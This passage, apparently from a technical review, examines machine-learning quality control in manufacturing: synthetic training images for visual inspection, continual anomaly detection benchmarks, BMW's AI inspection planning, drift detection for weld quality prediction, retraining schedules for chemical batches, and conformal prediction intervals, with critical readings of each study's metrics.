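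An accuracy of 0.74 still means about one photograph in four was classified wrongly, which would make the system useless on a production line. But the 300 photographs are a much harsher test than most real changes, because a plant that replaces its lamps does not also strip the door and put objects in front of it. The losses after an ordinary change probably lie between the two columns. It is hard to say where, because the study gives one score for all the changes together, including lighting, angle and obstruction.

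Even so, other plants could repeat this test with little effort. A few hundred photographs, taken by hand under conditions that might one day occur on the line, revealed a weakness that 500 production photographs had not. It also matters that the photographs were real, because the draft European rule on AI in medicine manufacturing, discussed later, urges caution about generated test data.

### Which kinds of variety matter

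Huber and colleagues also changed one element of the rendering at a time. They tried seven types of background, from real factory photographs to abstract textures. Accuracy on the varied photographs ranged from 0.72 to 0.76, which they attributed to chance differences between training runs. All seven scored 100% on the production photographs, so the ordinary test set again could not have been used to choose between them.

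Leaving out the pixel noise lowered accuracy from 0.74 to 0.69. Huber and colleagues count this as a real effect, though the drop is barely larger than the spread they dismissed for backgrounds. Adding stray objects to the scenes lowered accuracy further, to 0.64 with simple shapes and 0.61 with detailed models of everyday things. Tobin and co-workers had found such objects essential. Huber and colleagues suspect that here the objects partly hid the screws during training, and that the model overfitted to this.

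Backgrounds may matter more when there are few images. Araya-Martinez and co-workers limited themselves to 200 synthetic training images of car body parts and containers. They had a language model describe a few unlabelled photographs from the real site. An image generator used the descriptions to draw new backgrounds for half the renderings, and the software pasted the original parts back in. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the parts, with fewer false detections, and draws accurate boxes around them.

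| 200 training images | Mean average precision on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary randomised renderings | 0.697 |
| Renderings chosen for a brightness like the real site's | 0.720 |
| Renderings chosen for a coarse visual likeness to the real site | 0.726 |
| Half redrawn in the style of the real photographs | 0.658 |
| Half with backgrounds from unrelated descriptions | 0.731 |
| Half with backgrounds from descriptions of the real site | 0.739 |

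Most of the gain came from using generated backgrounds. Generating them from descriptions of the real site added only 0.008 over using unrelated descriptions, and this difference could easily be chance because each result comes from a single training run. The score for the hardest part rose from 0.519 to 0.639, while the score for another part fell slightly.

A plant may not need to accept the limit of 200 images. Araya-Martinez and colleagues justify it by cost, energy and time, but they also write that generating a background is orders of magnitude more expensive than rendering an image. Earlier work they cite found that with a few thousand renderings, simple selection could achieve higher accuracy than generated images with less computation. At two seconds per image, rendering a few thousand more seems easier for a plant with good design data.

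### Where rendering stops helping

Huber and colleagues report trying their method on more than ten further inspections but give no results. Their published cases all involve rigid parts. Flexible parts such as wires are difficult because they can lie in many ways, and someone has to model each one by hand. Even then, the results are often disappointing. Their models also did poorly on real images that were very noisy, blurred or badly lit, so a failing camera remains a problem even for a model trained on varied images.

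The choice of inspections is another limit of the study. A plant can render a missing screw by leaving the screw out, and a wrong label by using a different label. Scratches, dents and cracks do not appear in the design data, so a plant would have to model what such damage looks like before it could render it. The study does not test whether this works.

### Updating a model as products arrive

If rendering is not an option, a plant can use continual learning. The gearbox study by Bauer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, mentioned earlier, is about remanufacturing, in which a workshop restores used products and can't be sure which parts will come in next.

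Their method, multi-level feature fusion, combines the output of four stages of an image network. Early stages respond to simple features such as edges and rough patches, and later stages to whole objects. Engineers who reuse a network trained on everyday photographs often freeze it and feed only the last stage's output to a new classifier. In Bauer and colleagues' tests, this did clearly worse than retraining the whole network. Their method averages each of the four outputs over the image, passes each through its own small trainable layer, and joins the results for a small classifier. It equalled or nearly equalled full retraining on gearbox parts, hot-rolled steel and cracks. Their explanation is that a defect is often just an edge or a rough surface, which the last stage no longer represents well.

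For one network, the method trains 1.5 million parameters, while full retraining trains 86.9 million. It doesn't reduce the number of trained parameters for the smallest of the four networks, because the add-on has about as many parameters as the network. The frozen part never changes, so the plant can also store that part's outputs for old images and reuse them after each update.

To measure forgetting, the researchers trained the model on five groups of gearbox parts in turn, using 1,500 images from each group and mixing in 25, 250 or 1,000 stored images of earlier parts. Fusion's advantage depended on having few stored images, but even with 1,000, full retraining never beat it by more than about one percentage point. Four elaborate methods of choosing which old images to replay performed about as well as picking them at random.

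For a new variant, a model's score on groups it had not yet learned is more relevant. Fully retrained networks averaged an F1 of 0.66 to 0.76 on these groups, and networks with fusion averaged 0.75 to 0.78. Fusion scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, but even 0.78 is too low to leave an inspection to the model. Storing more old images did not reliably help here either. The model becomes good at a new part only after training on it, which in this experiment took 1,500 labelled images, both good and defective. The method therefore reduces forgetting and computation, but does not solve the shortage of defect photographs.

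### Learning only from good parts

Anomaly detection learns what good parts look like and flags whatever differs, so it needs no defect photographs. One method, PatchCore, stores numerical descriptions of small patches from good images and scores each patch of a new image by its distance to the nearest stored one. Good images of a new variant are available from its first day, so anomaly detection suits the BMW problem better, provided that the model can learn new parts without losing what it learned about old ones.

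In *InCLAD*, Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo (2026) built a benchmark to test this. They used five public collections of industrial images, each with 3 to 15 types of product or surface, for a total of 46 types. Models learned the types one after another, using only images of defect-free examples. Each collection was tested in three orders (easy to hard, hard to easy and random), and two more sequences mixed 27 types from all five collections, for a total of 17 sequences.

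They score a model by its ROC-AUC, the probability that it gives a random defective image a higher anomaly score than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5. Write R(i, j) for the score on product j after the model has learned products 1 to i, and N for the number of products. The benchmark then uses two measures:

continual ROC-AUC = average of R(i, j) over all i ≥ j

backward transfer = average of R(i, j) − R(j, j) over all i > j

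The first averages over everything the model should know at each point in its life. The second compares each later score with the score immediately after learning that product, so a negative value means forgetting. For example:

| After learning | Score on product 1 | Score on product 2 | Score on product 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 0.95 | | |
| Product 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Product 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

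The continual ROC-AUC, the average of the six scores, is 0.825. Backward transfer, the average of −0.15, −0.30 and −0.15, is −0.20. The model always does well on the newest product, so a plant that tested only that product would not notice the drop in scores on earlier ones.

Marcjan and co-workers ran nine detection methods in two versions, a naive one that moves on to each new product and a continual one. Six of the continual versions replay stored images at every update, whereas a weld-quality system in the next section replays old data only after an alarm. The other three, including PatchCore, keep a separate memory for each product and judge each image using the memory that fits it best.

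| Average over the five collections | Naive | Continual |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, is the image defective? | 0.588 | 0.737 |
| Backward transfer, same task | −0.088 | −0.027 |
| ROC-AUC, which pixels are defective? | 0.718 | 0.860 |
| Backward transfer, same task | −0.074 | −0.010 |

The naive models were close to guessing. The continual ones were clearly better, but their average score of 0.737 means they would still rank a good image as more anomalous than a defective one about a quarter of the time. That average includes weak methods. On the mixed sequences, where Marcjan and colleagues ran only the three best methods, the continual versions scored about 0.79 and the naive ones 0.53 to 0.55. Scores were also higher when easy products came first (0.764) than when hard ones did (0.708), but a car plant can't realistically schedule its launches by ease of inspection.

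The published figures for forgetting look too small. In the mixed sequence from easy to hard, the naive models had a continual ROC-AUC of 0.526 and a backward transfer of −0.026. Under the formulas for these two measures, this means the models scored only about 0.55 on a typical product immediately after learning it. But Marcjan and colleagues report that the naive models were often strong on the product they had just learned, and separate models trained on single products averaged above 0.8 on 37 of the 46 products. The real loss on old products was therefore probably much larger than 0.026, and the ROC-AUC scores are a better guide than the backward transfer figures.

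The benchmark also sets a harder problem than many car plants face. Its models are not given the product's identity, whereas an assembly line has the order data for every car. BMW's badge check at Dingolfing already uses these data. A plant could keep one small model for each variant and load the right one when the car arrives. Adding a variant would then leave the existing models unchanged. This requires storage and upkeep, and a new variant gets no benefit from the old ones. But where an inspection covers few variants, as with 12 type labels, it may be the simplest way to prevent forgetting.

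Separate memories become slow if the software has to search them all. CFA, one of the three best methods, took under 10 minutes to evaluate a collection of 15 products in its naive version and 52 minutes in its continual version. It also rebuilds its memories from the good images of every earlier product, so its results are weak evidence of what a plant can do with limited storage. Marcjan and colleagues acknowledge that public image collections leave out many of the changes in a real factory, including new inspection hardware and different quality standards.

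### Choosing what to inspect on each car

BMW is also trying a different use of AI at its Regensburg plant, to help decide what inspectors should check. BMW Group's *Artificial intelligence as a quality booster* (2025) describes the pilot project GenAI4Q, which the plant developed with the Munich startup Datagon AI. The plant finishes a car every 57 seconds, about 1,400 a day, with combustion, hybrid and electric cars on one line. For each car, the system uses the car's model and equipment and live production data to create an ordered list of inspection steps, which it sends to a smartphone app. Inspectors can dictate their findings, which the system transcribes into standard codes. Trained staff still inspect every car, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *BMW Regensburg deploys GenAI to reinvent quality checks*.

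BMW has published an outline of how the system works but no figures on its performance, such as the time saved or the number of defects that inspectors find or miss with the new lists. The trade article *BMW develops next-level digital manufacturing at Landshut and Regensburg plants* credits the system with fewer unnecessary checks and better speed and reliability, but also gives no figures. In a later release, BMW Group (2026) mentions AI for quality controls in assembly as one example of the digitalisation that helped Regensburg cut its costs by more than a quarter since 2019. It does not say how much of that reduction, if any, came from GenAI4Q.

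A new variant is the hardest case for such a system, because there are no past findings from which to predict where its faults will be. The system's mistakes could also go unnoticed. If it drops a check, inspectors may not record the fault that the check would have found, and dropping it will then look right in the data. Giving a random sample of cars the full inspection would solve this, and would also provide the miss rate, which BMW's account doesn't include.

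## Weld quality prediction when the joint type changes

Weld quality depends largely on what the metal looks like inside, which an ordinary photograph can't show. In gas metal arc welding, common in car making and shipbuilding, a machine feeds a metal wire towards the workpiece, and an electric arc between the two melts the wire's tip. Droplets fall into a small pool of molten metal on the workpiece, and the pool solidifies into a seam that joins the sheets. A shielding gas keeps air away from the hot metal.

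Hahn, Maack and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deep Learning-based Online Quality Prediction System for Welding Processes*, describe one cycle of pulsed welding. The current rises steeply to form a droplet, drops as the droplet detaches, and settles at a low level before the next pulse. Instruments can record current and voltage 100,000 times a second. A single cycle is largely random and hardly affects the seam. For example, a droplet may stay on the wire and keep growing into the next cycle. A model therefore needs data from many consecutive cycles.

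Labelling a weld reliably requires cutting it open. The University of Wuppertal and FEF, a welding technology company in Aachen, did this in a joint research project that ended in 2024. The project's final report, *Analysesystem zum qualitätsmotivierten Inline-Monitoring für Schweißprozesse auf Basis von Methoden künstlicher Intelligenz* by Maack, Hahn and colleagues, describes how FEF sawed out samples, embedded and prepared them in its laboratory, and examined the cross-sections. Hahn, Maack and colleagues (2023) note that for small batches this costs far too much relative to the revenue. X-rays leave the part intact, but they are expensive, need safety precautions and are hard to configure for each set-up. Because a cross-section shows only one point along the seam, the project also used visual inspection and laser scans of the surface.

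### Training on one joint, testing on another

In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) wanted to reduce the number of labels by updating a model only when the welds had changed. They used 157,965 labelled cycles from overlap joints, where one sheet lies partly on top of the other, and T-joints, where one sheet stands upright on the other. Heat flows away differently in a T-joint, which slightly alters the current, the voltage and the rhythm of the cycles.

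| Data | Cycles | Substandard |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap joints, training | 48,758 | 62% |
| Overlap joints, validation | 4,676 | 47% |
| T-joints, test | 104,531 | 44% |

The test therefore combines a new joint with a label shift. All three shares are also far above what a working plant would tolerate, because the project produced many bad welds on purpose. The number of cycles overstates the amount of independent evidence. The researchers examined cross-sections at set intervals along each seam, so one cut must have supplied the label for many neighbouring cycles.

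### How the model turns a weld into tokens

The model treats a weld somewhat as a language model treats a sentence:

1. Software finds where each cycle starts and ends and brings all cycles to the same length. The public dataset, *Metal Arc Welding* (2025), stores each cycle as 200 voltage and 200 current values.
2. A neural network called an encoder compresses stretches of the signal into short lists of numbers.
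3. The model compares each list with a codebook, a limited set of such lists that it learned during training, and keeps only the number of the closest entry. This number is a token.
4. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads the tokens in order and predicts the next one. It also learns to classify the weld as satisfactory or substandard.

To learn a useful codebook, the encoder trains together with a decoder that has to rebuild the original signal from the tokens. Neither this training nor predicting the next token needs labels. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same kind of data, uses one token for every 25 time steps, so a cycle of 200 steps would become eight tokens.

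The transformer gives every possible next token a probability. If the actual next token had a low probability, the model was surprised by it, so to speak. The out-of-distribution score is the average surprise over a sequence of T tokens, known as the average negative log-likelihood:

S(z) = −(1/T) Σ log p(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}), summed from t = 1 to T

If the model gave four successive tokens of an overlap joint probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, the score would be 0.34, using natural logarithms. If it gave four tokens of a T-joint probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.4, the score would be 1.61. A high score means that the sequence is unlike those in the training data, not necessarily that the weld is bad. A type of bad weld that was common in training will score low.

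The codebook can hide a change, because the model has to describe a new pattern with entries it learned from old patterns. *Robust Monitoring of Arc Welding Processes* (2026) criticises a related weakness in camera-based systems that first learn to compress the data and then learn how the weld develops over time. It argues for learning both together.

Unfamiliar data can also score low for the more basic reason that a high likelihood does not mean the data resembles the training set. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), for example, models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which used recordings of brain activity, completely flat signals got the highest likelihood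 of all. A dead voltage sensor might likewise produce a repetitive run of tokens that is easy to predict.

One explanation is that the most probable outcome can be one that nobody would ever see. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists this among several competing explanations, along with errors in the models and the influence of low-level detail. A better model of the training data doesn't necessarily separate old from new data better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a simple example in which the exact model does this less well than a badly wrong one.

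In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, however, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that likelihood worked as well as leading methods when calculated on the features of a pretrained network instead of on raw images. Weld tokens are also learned features, which is encouraging, but Hahn and colleagues tested changes in joints and settings, not broken sensors. A plant could cheaply protect itself by also checking welds whose score is unusually low.

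### Where the alarm begins

A score needs a threshold above which the system treats a weld as unfamiliar. Hahn and co-workers set it using only the overlap joints kept for validation, which makes sense because a plant has no labelled examples of a joint it has never made. They divided these cycles into those the model had classified correctly and those it had got wrong. They then chose the threshold θ that best separated the two groups:

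threshold = the θ with the largest TPR(θ) − FPR(θ)

Here TPR is the share of wrong predictions that score above θ, and FPR is the share of correct predictions that do. Youden's J is TPR minus FPR. Suppose the model classifies 65 of 100 cycles correctly and 35 wrongly. A threshold that flags 21 of the wrong predictions and 13 of the correct ones has a J of 60% − 20% = 40%. A lower threshold might flag 28 of the wrong predictions and 39 of the correct ones, for a J of 80% − 60% = 20%, so the method would choose the higher threshold.

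That threshold would still flag 34 of 100 cycles even when nothing has changed. It marks the score above which the model tends to make mistakes on familiar joints, not the score that separates familiar joints from unfamiliar ones. An alarm therefore needs a second rule for how many cycles must score above the threshold before the model is updated. Hahn and colleagues don't specify one, so a plant that copied the method would have to set its own.

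### What a detection score of 0.35 means

To compare detectors, the study introduces its own score, which combines how well the model classifies familiar data (ID) with how much worse it does on unfamiliar data (OOD). With the weighting that Hahn and co-workers chose, the formula simplifies to:

score = 1 − OOD / (1.5 × ID)

Both quantities are F1 scores for weld quality. The same classifier gets different scores with different detectors, so the familiar and unfamiliar groups must depend on how each detector sorts the welds. If the classifier does equally well on both groups, the score is 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. The last column of the table below follows from the formula.

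| Detector, all with the same model | Score, average of five training runs | F1 on unfamiliar data relative to familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the next token | 0.35 ± 0.08 | 98% |
| Vacuity (how little evidence the classifier has for either answer) | 0.34 ± 0.02 | 99% |
| Highest class probability | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 105% |
| Error in rebuilding the signal | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 108% |
| ODIN (a refined version of class probability) | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 113% |
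| Distance to the nearest codebook entry | 0.20 ± 0.08 | 120% |
| Mahalanobis distance from the training data | 0.05 ± 0.14 | 143% |

The study gives no good reason to prefer the token method to vacuity, although Hahn and colleagues call it superior. The token method's lead is 0.01, its results varied by 0.08 between training runs, and vacuity was much more consistent. The more serious problem is that 0.35 is barely above the 0.33 that a detector would get if the classifier did equally well on both groups. With the other five detectors, the classifier did better on the welds that counted as unfamiliar.

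The score can also rank a worse model higher. A model with an F1 of 0.8 on both familiar and unfamiliar welds scores 0.33, while a model with 0.6 on familiar welds and 0.3 on unfamiliar ones scores 0.67, even though the first model is better on both. A change in the data can also make a task easier. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model that predicted income from census records was 9.5 percentage points more accurate on women than on the men it was trained on. A detector that correctly recognised the women as unfamiliar would do badly under the welding study's score.

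The study could have reported how often each detector ranks a T-joint as less familiar than an overlap joint, which is the ROC-AUC used in the camera benchmark. Hahn and colleagues object that ROC-AUC ignores both the choice of threshold and the quality predictions. That is a fair reason to report another measure as well, but without ROC-AUC readers cannot tell how well the detectors recognise a new joint.

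The classifier itself was weak. Its F1 and accuracy were both 0.65, and the next best F1 was 0.56. If these figures refer to the overlap joints in the validation set, as the study's method suggests, calling every weld satisfactory would have given an accuracy of 0.53. Zhang (2025), in *How Deep Learning and Generative AI Empower Advanced Welding Manufacturing Processes*, cautions that it is hard to know whether a process signal contains enough information to predict quality. The signal here probably contains enough for better predictions than these, since Maack and colleagues report 80% accuracy and an F1 of 0.77 for the same type of model on new combinations of settings, using a dataset that included both joints. Training on a wider range of welds may have helped more than any detector could.

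### Fifty-three production situations

In the second experiment, Hahn and co-workers took a trained model through 53 successive situations. Each added welds drawn from the two joint types and made with new combinations of settings. They compared never updating the model, updating it in every situation, and updating it only after the token method raised an alarm.

Both updating strategies used experience replay, mixing stored labelled welds with the new ones at each update. This suits welding, since a plant can easily keep old recordings and has already paid for their labels. But if the system mixes 100 new cycles with 1,000 old ones, the new joint makes up only 9% of the training data and the model may learn it slowly. With far fewer old cycles, the model may lose accuracy on earlier data, as the camera inspection models did. In an earlier test by Maack and colleagues, replay raised accuracy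 from 69% to 81% without making predictions on the old data worse.

The static model became steadily worse over the 53 situations, so at least some of the changes were harmful. The alarm strategy updated the model 17 times. It did worse than the model that was updated every time around situations 10 to 15, when the first large changes occurred, but roughly matched it from about situation 20.

The study's headline figure, a 67.9% reduction in labelling, comes from skipping 36 of 53 updates. It assumes that every situation needs the same number of labels, and the saving applies only to a plant that would otherwise update its model every time. A plant that never updates its model would have to start cutting welds open to get labels.

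The experiment lacks the most important comparison for the detector, which is with a fixed update schedule like those in the next section. A plant that updated its model in every third situation would also make 17 updates and save 67.9%. If it did equally well, the saving would come from updating less often, and the alarms would add nothing. The car sequencing study gives some reason to suspect this, since nearly all of its gain came from relearning and almost none from the drift detector. Hahn and colleagues also show the results only as curves, without an average F1 for each strategy, so it is hard to tell how close the "comparable" results are.

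The temporary loss would probably last longer in a factory than in the simulation, where all the labels were already available. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making predictions between the decision to retrain and the arrival of the new model. In welding, that interval includes sawing, preparing and examining the samples.

### From the test cell to a carmaker

In the wider project, several things changed besides the joint. When the researchers replaced the power source with one from another manufacturer, the current followed a different curve even at identical settings. A carmaker then supplied recordings from the welding of body parts. The torch was not accessible there, so the voltage readings had to come from the power source, which altered the signal again. The recordings also continued while the robot moved between welds, and the model had to learn to ignore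 those parts. The plant used a low-heat process in which the current rises a second time in every cycle, so the team also had to adapt the software that finds the cycles.

The carmaker could not collect any quality data, for unforeseen reasons. Maack and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate the predictions there, although elsewhere in their report they describe the model's performance on the carmaker's system as comparable to earlier results. They retrained the model on 40,313 cycles from 102 welds made with the low-heat process and tested it at FEF's site instead, where its accuracy was 79%. Members of the project have since founded a company to sell such systems, so an independent test would be valuable.

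### When no alarm comes

A false alarm leads to some unnecessary labeling, but a missed alarm can do much more harm because the plant keeps trusting a model that has stopped working. For example, a new batch of steel might crack more easily but produce the same current and voltage as the old one. This is concept drift without data drift, which alarms based only on inputs cannot detect, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) also points out.

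Maack and colleagues found that some changes in the welding settings left the signals unaltered, and argued that retraining could be skipped in those cases. Skipping it is safe only if weld quality has not changed either. When they deliberately introduced faults such as dirty sheets or a badly positioned torch, some of the welds were still good, so even a correct alarm may call for no action. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also notes that a detected change does not imply that retraining will help.

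*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of mistakes. In an invented example, each update requires cutting open 50 welds at €50 each, so skipping 36 updates saves €90,000. If a single missed change causes the model to pass 100 bad welds that an updated model would have caught, an average cost of €900 per bad weld cancels that saving. In some products, a bad weld costs far more. Naddaf Shargh, Naddaf-Sh and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Models for Multivariate Time-series Defect Classification of Arc Stud Welding*, write that one bad stud weld can mean scrapping an entire structure.

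These costs should also influence the threshold. If a share h of all situations brings a harmful change, the expected cost per situation is:

h × (share of harmful changes missed) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − h) × (share of false alarms) × (cost of a needless update)

Youden's J weights both error rates equally, so it minimises this cost only if h × (cost of a miss) equals (1 − h) × (cost of a needless update). If one situation in ten involves a harmful change, a miss would have to cost nine times as much as a needless update. In the example, a miss costs €90,000 and an update €2,500, which is 36 times as much, so the plant should set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

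No threshold can detect changes that don't alter the signals. Some newer methods try to estimate harm without labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* describes one from 2024 that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. But the second model was also trained on old data, so it would presumably miss the brittle steel too.

The dependable remedy is to cut open a few randomly chosen welds even when there is no alarm, and to compare the model's current error rate with its normal one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly defines a harmful shift as an excessive rise in a model's expected loss. If the plant checked ten welds in each situation without an alarm, it would have 50 results after five such situations. A model with 80% accuracy should get about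 10 of these wrong, and one that has dropped to 60% should get about 20 wrong. Chance usually changes these counts by only about 3. Smaller drops take far more labels to confirm. Even with 1,280 samples, *When to Trust a PFN* treats a drop of less than about 4.8 percentage points as possibly due to chance. In the example, the random checks would reduce the saving in labelling from 68% to 54%.

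## Chemical batch quality after a supplier moves production

A chemical plant measures its finished batches as part of normal quality control, so it gets labels without the sawing and polishing that welds require. It can therefore retrain a model often. Gao and colleagues, who all worked for the German company Merck KGaA or its affiliates, studied how often a plant should retrain, using five years of records on about 1,200 batches of one chemical mixture for chipmaking. During those years, a raw material supplier moved production to another site, and about 30% of the batches reflect the move.

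The model is meant to help planners choose raw materials before production starts. Each delivery, or lot, comes with its own test results. The system simulates many combinations of the lots in stock, and a random forest predicts the quality of each resulting product from the lots' test results and environmental conditions. The system then recommends combinations that should keep the product within its control limits, the bounds within which the process is expected to stay. The study covers a single quality property, and a plant would typically need a separate model for each property.

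To see how the materials had changed, Gao and colleagues used principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible. When they plotted two of these numbers, the batches from before and after the move formed clearly separate clusters, although the supplier was nominally delivering the same material. A second plot covered more than 40 months and showed slow, persistent drift, which they attribute to equipment wear, temperature, humidity and ageing materials.

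The paper concludes from the two clusters in its plots of material properties that the supplier's move altered the relationships the model had learned (concept drift). But the plots contain only the model's inputs, so they show that the inputs changed (data drift), not that those relationships did. The model's errors also grew, but data drift, concept drift or both could have caused that.

### Errors as a share of the control range

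An error of two units may be trivial for one property and serious for another. Gao and colleagues therefore divide each error by the distance between the control limits:

normalised error = |actual − predicted| / (upper control limit − lower control limit)

Suppose the limits are 94 and 106, so the range is 12. If the model predicts 100 and the batch measures 102, the normalised error is 2/12, or 17%. If the batch measures 107, the error is 7/12, or 58%, and the batch is outside the limits even though the model predicted the exact centre. This is why the study grades errors above half the range as poor.

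The limits span six standard deviations, centred on the process mean. The last column of the table is a calculation, not a result from the study. It shows the grades that a "model" that always predicts the process mean would get if the process were stable and its values were normally distributed.

| Grade | Error as a share of the control range | Error in standard deviations | Always predicting the mean |
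|---|---|---|---|
| Good | up to 25% | up to 1.5 | 87% of batches |
| Mediocre | 25–50% | 1.5 to 3 | 13% |
| Poor | over 50% | over 3 | 0.3% |

On a stable process, a model can get mostly good grades without having learned anything about raw materials. The study compares retrained models only with a model that is never retrained. Some of the gain from retraining may come from learning the current average, which a plant could estimate by averaging its last few batches. Merck's process was not that stable, but a comparison with this simple average would still have been useful.

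### How often to retrain

The benchmark replayed the records with different retraining intervals, using either a sliding window of the latest 100 batches or an expanding window of all batches so far. Some runs also retuned the model at each retraining by searching again for the best number of trees and maximum depth. The plant typically makes three or four batches a week, so retraining every 5 batches means every nine to twelve days, and every 100 batches means every six to eight months.

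Without retraining, the model repeatedly made errors larger than the control range. Retraining every 100 batches helped only marginally. This is expected after a sudden change, because the first retraining comes on average 50 batches later, when half the data in a 100-batch window still come from the old material. The plant then uses that model for another 100 batches. With retraining every 5 batches, a model trained on the same mix of data is replaced after 5 batches.

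Retraining every 5 batches helped much more, but the study gives very different figures for how much:

| Reduction compared with never retraining | Sudden shift | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|
| "Out-of-range" predictions, sliding window | about 80% | about 80% |
| Mediocre predictions | about 50% | about 20% (5–15% with an expanding window) |
| Poor predictions | 25–30% | 10–15% |

The 80% comes from a figure that plots individual errors and marks those above half the control range in red. If "out-of-range" refers to these red markers, it means the same as "poor", and the first and last rows contradict each other.

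The most likely explanation is that the figures measure different things. At one point, Gao and colleagues define the benchmark's mediocre results as consecutive instances, which suggests that the benchmark counts runs of poor predictions rather than single ones. Suppose a static model makes 100 poor predictions in 10 runs of 10. If retraining leaves 20 poor predictions in 7 shorter runs, poor predictions have fallen by 80% and runs by 30%. The 80% may also refer only to the very largest errors. The study doesn't settle this, so a plant deciding whether retraining is worth the effort should plan with the smaller figures.

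### Does the recommendation hold up?

Gao and colleagues recommend retraining every five batches without retuning. The evidence for frequent retraining is good, since results improved almost steadily as the interval shrank. But five batches was the shortest interval in the benchmark and gave the best results, so an even shorter one may be better. At three or four batches a week, retraining after every batch would be feasible.

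They did not test retraining on an alarm, as in the welding study, and argue that it could hardly do better than such a frequent schedule. Simulations in *When to Retrain* partly support this argument. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings and the number of retrainings was strictly limited, retraining on a schedule gave accuracy 8.6 to 16 percentage points higher than retraining on either of two kinds of alarm, under sudden and gradual drift. One kind of alarm used up most of its retrainings on noise before the drift began, and the other often missed gradual drift. When the data switched back and forth between two states, the alarms did slightly better, though this could be chance. The simulations used a simple linear classifier, immediate labels and no factory data. Merck's plant also has no comparable limit on retraining, so wasted retrainings would matter less there.

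The same simulations showed that if preparing a new model takes longer than the interval between retrainings, the next retraining has to be skipped. If laboratory results, training and approval took two weeks at Merck's plant, retraining scheduled for every five batches would happen only every ten. Approval could take much longer where a plant has to retest every new version, as in medicine manufacturing.

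The evidence for the advice not to retune is weaker. Retuning made almost no difference to mediocre predictions, but it improved the figures for poor ones by 10 to 20 percentage points under both kinds of drift. The reductions of 25–30% and 10–15% in the table appear to be for retuned models. If so, retraining without retuning cut poor predictions by only 5–20% after the sudden shift, and its effect under gradual drift was somewhere between a 5% reduction and a 10% increase. That is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that its recommended strategy was superior under all drift conditions. Poor predictions are also the most likely to make a planner choose the wrong lots.

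Gao and colleagues object that retuning lengthens training by 40–60% and that poor predictions are rare in a well-run plant. The extra training time matters little, because training a random forest on 100 batches takes very little computing, as they acknowledge elsewhere. A better reason for caution is that results varied much more with retuning. With so few batches, a search for the best settings can easily fit noise. Gao and colleagues suggest retuning only when a model has done badly for some time. A plant could also retune after a known change, such as a supplier moving production.

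### Sliding or expanding window

After the supplier's move, both windows did about equally well at the five-batch interval. This is surprising because, a hundred batches after the move, the expanding window still held roughly 840 old batches and only 100 new ones. One plausible explanation is that the old and new materials had such different test results that a decision tree could separate them at a single branch and then predict new batches from new ones only. Old data would do more harm if the relationship between the inputs and batch quality had changed without a visible change in the inputs.

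Under gradual drift, the expanding window was steadier, reducing mediocre predictions by 5–15% at every retraining interval. The sliding window's results fluctuated, and when the model retrained only every 100 batches, some categories of bad prediction rose to as much as 140% of the level without retraining. Gao and colleagues suspect that a short window is too sensitive to the particular batches it contains. Seasons may also play a part, because 100 batches take about half a year, so a model could learn from winter batches and then have to predict summer ones.

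*Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) defines the ideal window length as the time for which the learned relationship stays the same. A plant usually knows how long that was only afterwards. Merck's researchers tried windows of 25, 50, 100 and 200 batches and found no significant gain beyond 100.

They lean towards the sliding window because it needs less computing, but with so few batches the saving hardly matters. The sliding window is a reasonable choice if the plant retrains every five batches. If retraining might happen only every few months, the expanding window looks safer.

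All these results come from one product, one quality property and one sudden shift, which occurred when a supplier moved production. The data are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can check whether another change of supplier would have given the same ranking.

### Adding a margin of error

Even frequent retraining did not eliminate the model's errors. Gao and colleagues therefore applied conformal prediction, which uses the size of the model's past errors to put an interval around each prediction.

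Suppose a plant sets aside nine batches that the model has not trained on, and the model's errors on them are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8 and 3.6. If the next batch comes from the same process, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. There is therefore a 90% chance that its error is not the largest, and so that the true value is within 3.6 of the prediction.

With control limits of 94 and 106, a combination of lots with a prediction of 100 has an interval from 96.4 to 103.6, which is within the limits, so it looks safe. A combination with a prediction of 103.5 has an interval from 99.9 to 107.1. The prediction is within the limits, but the interval extends above the upper limit, so the planner may prefer other lots.

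In general, with n batches set aside and an accepted miss rate of α:

interval = prediction ± the k-th smallest error, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

Conformal prediction works with any model and any distribution of errors, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains. A bad model gets wide intervals. Coverage is the proportion of true values that fall inside their intervals. The guarantee is for average coverage, so a method can cover easy cases too often and hard ones too rarely.

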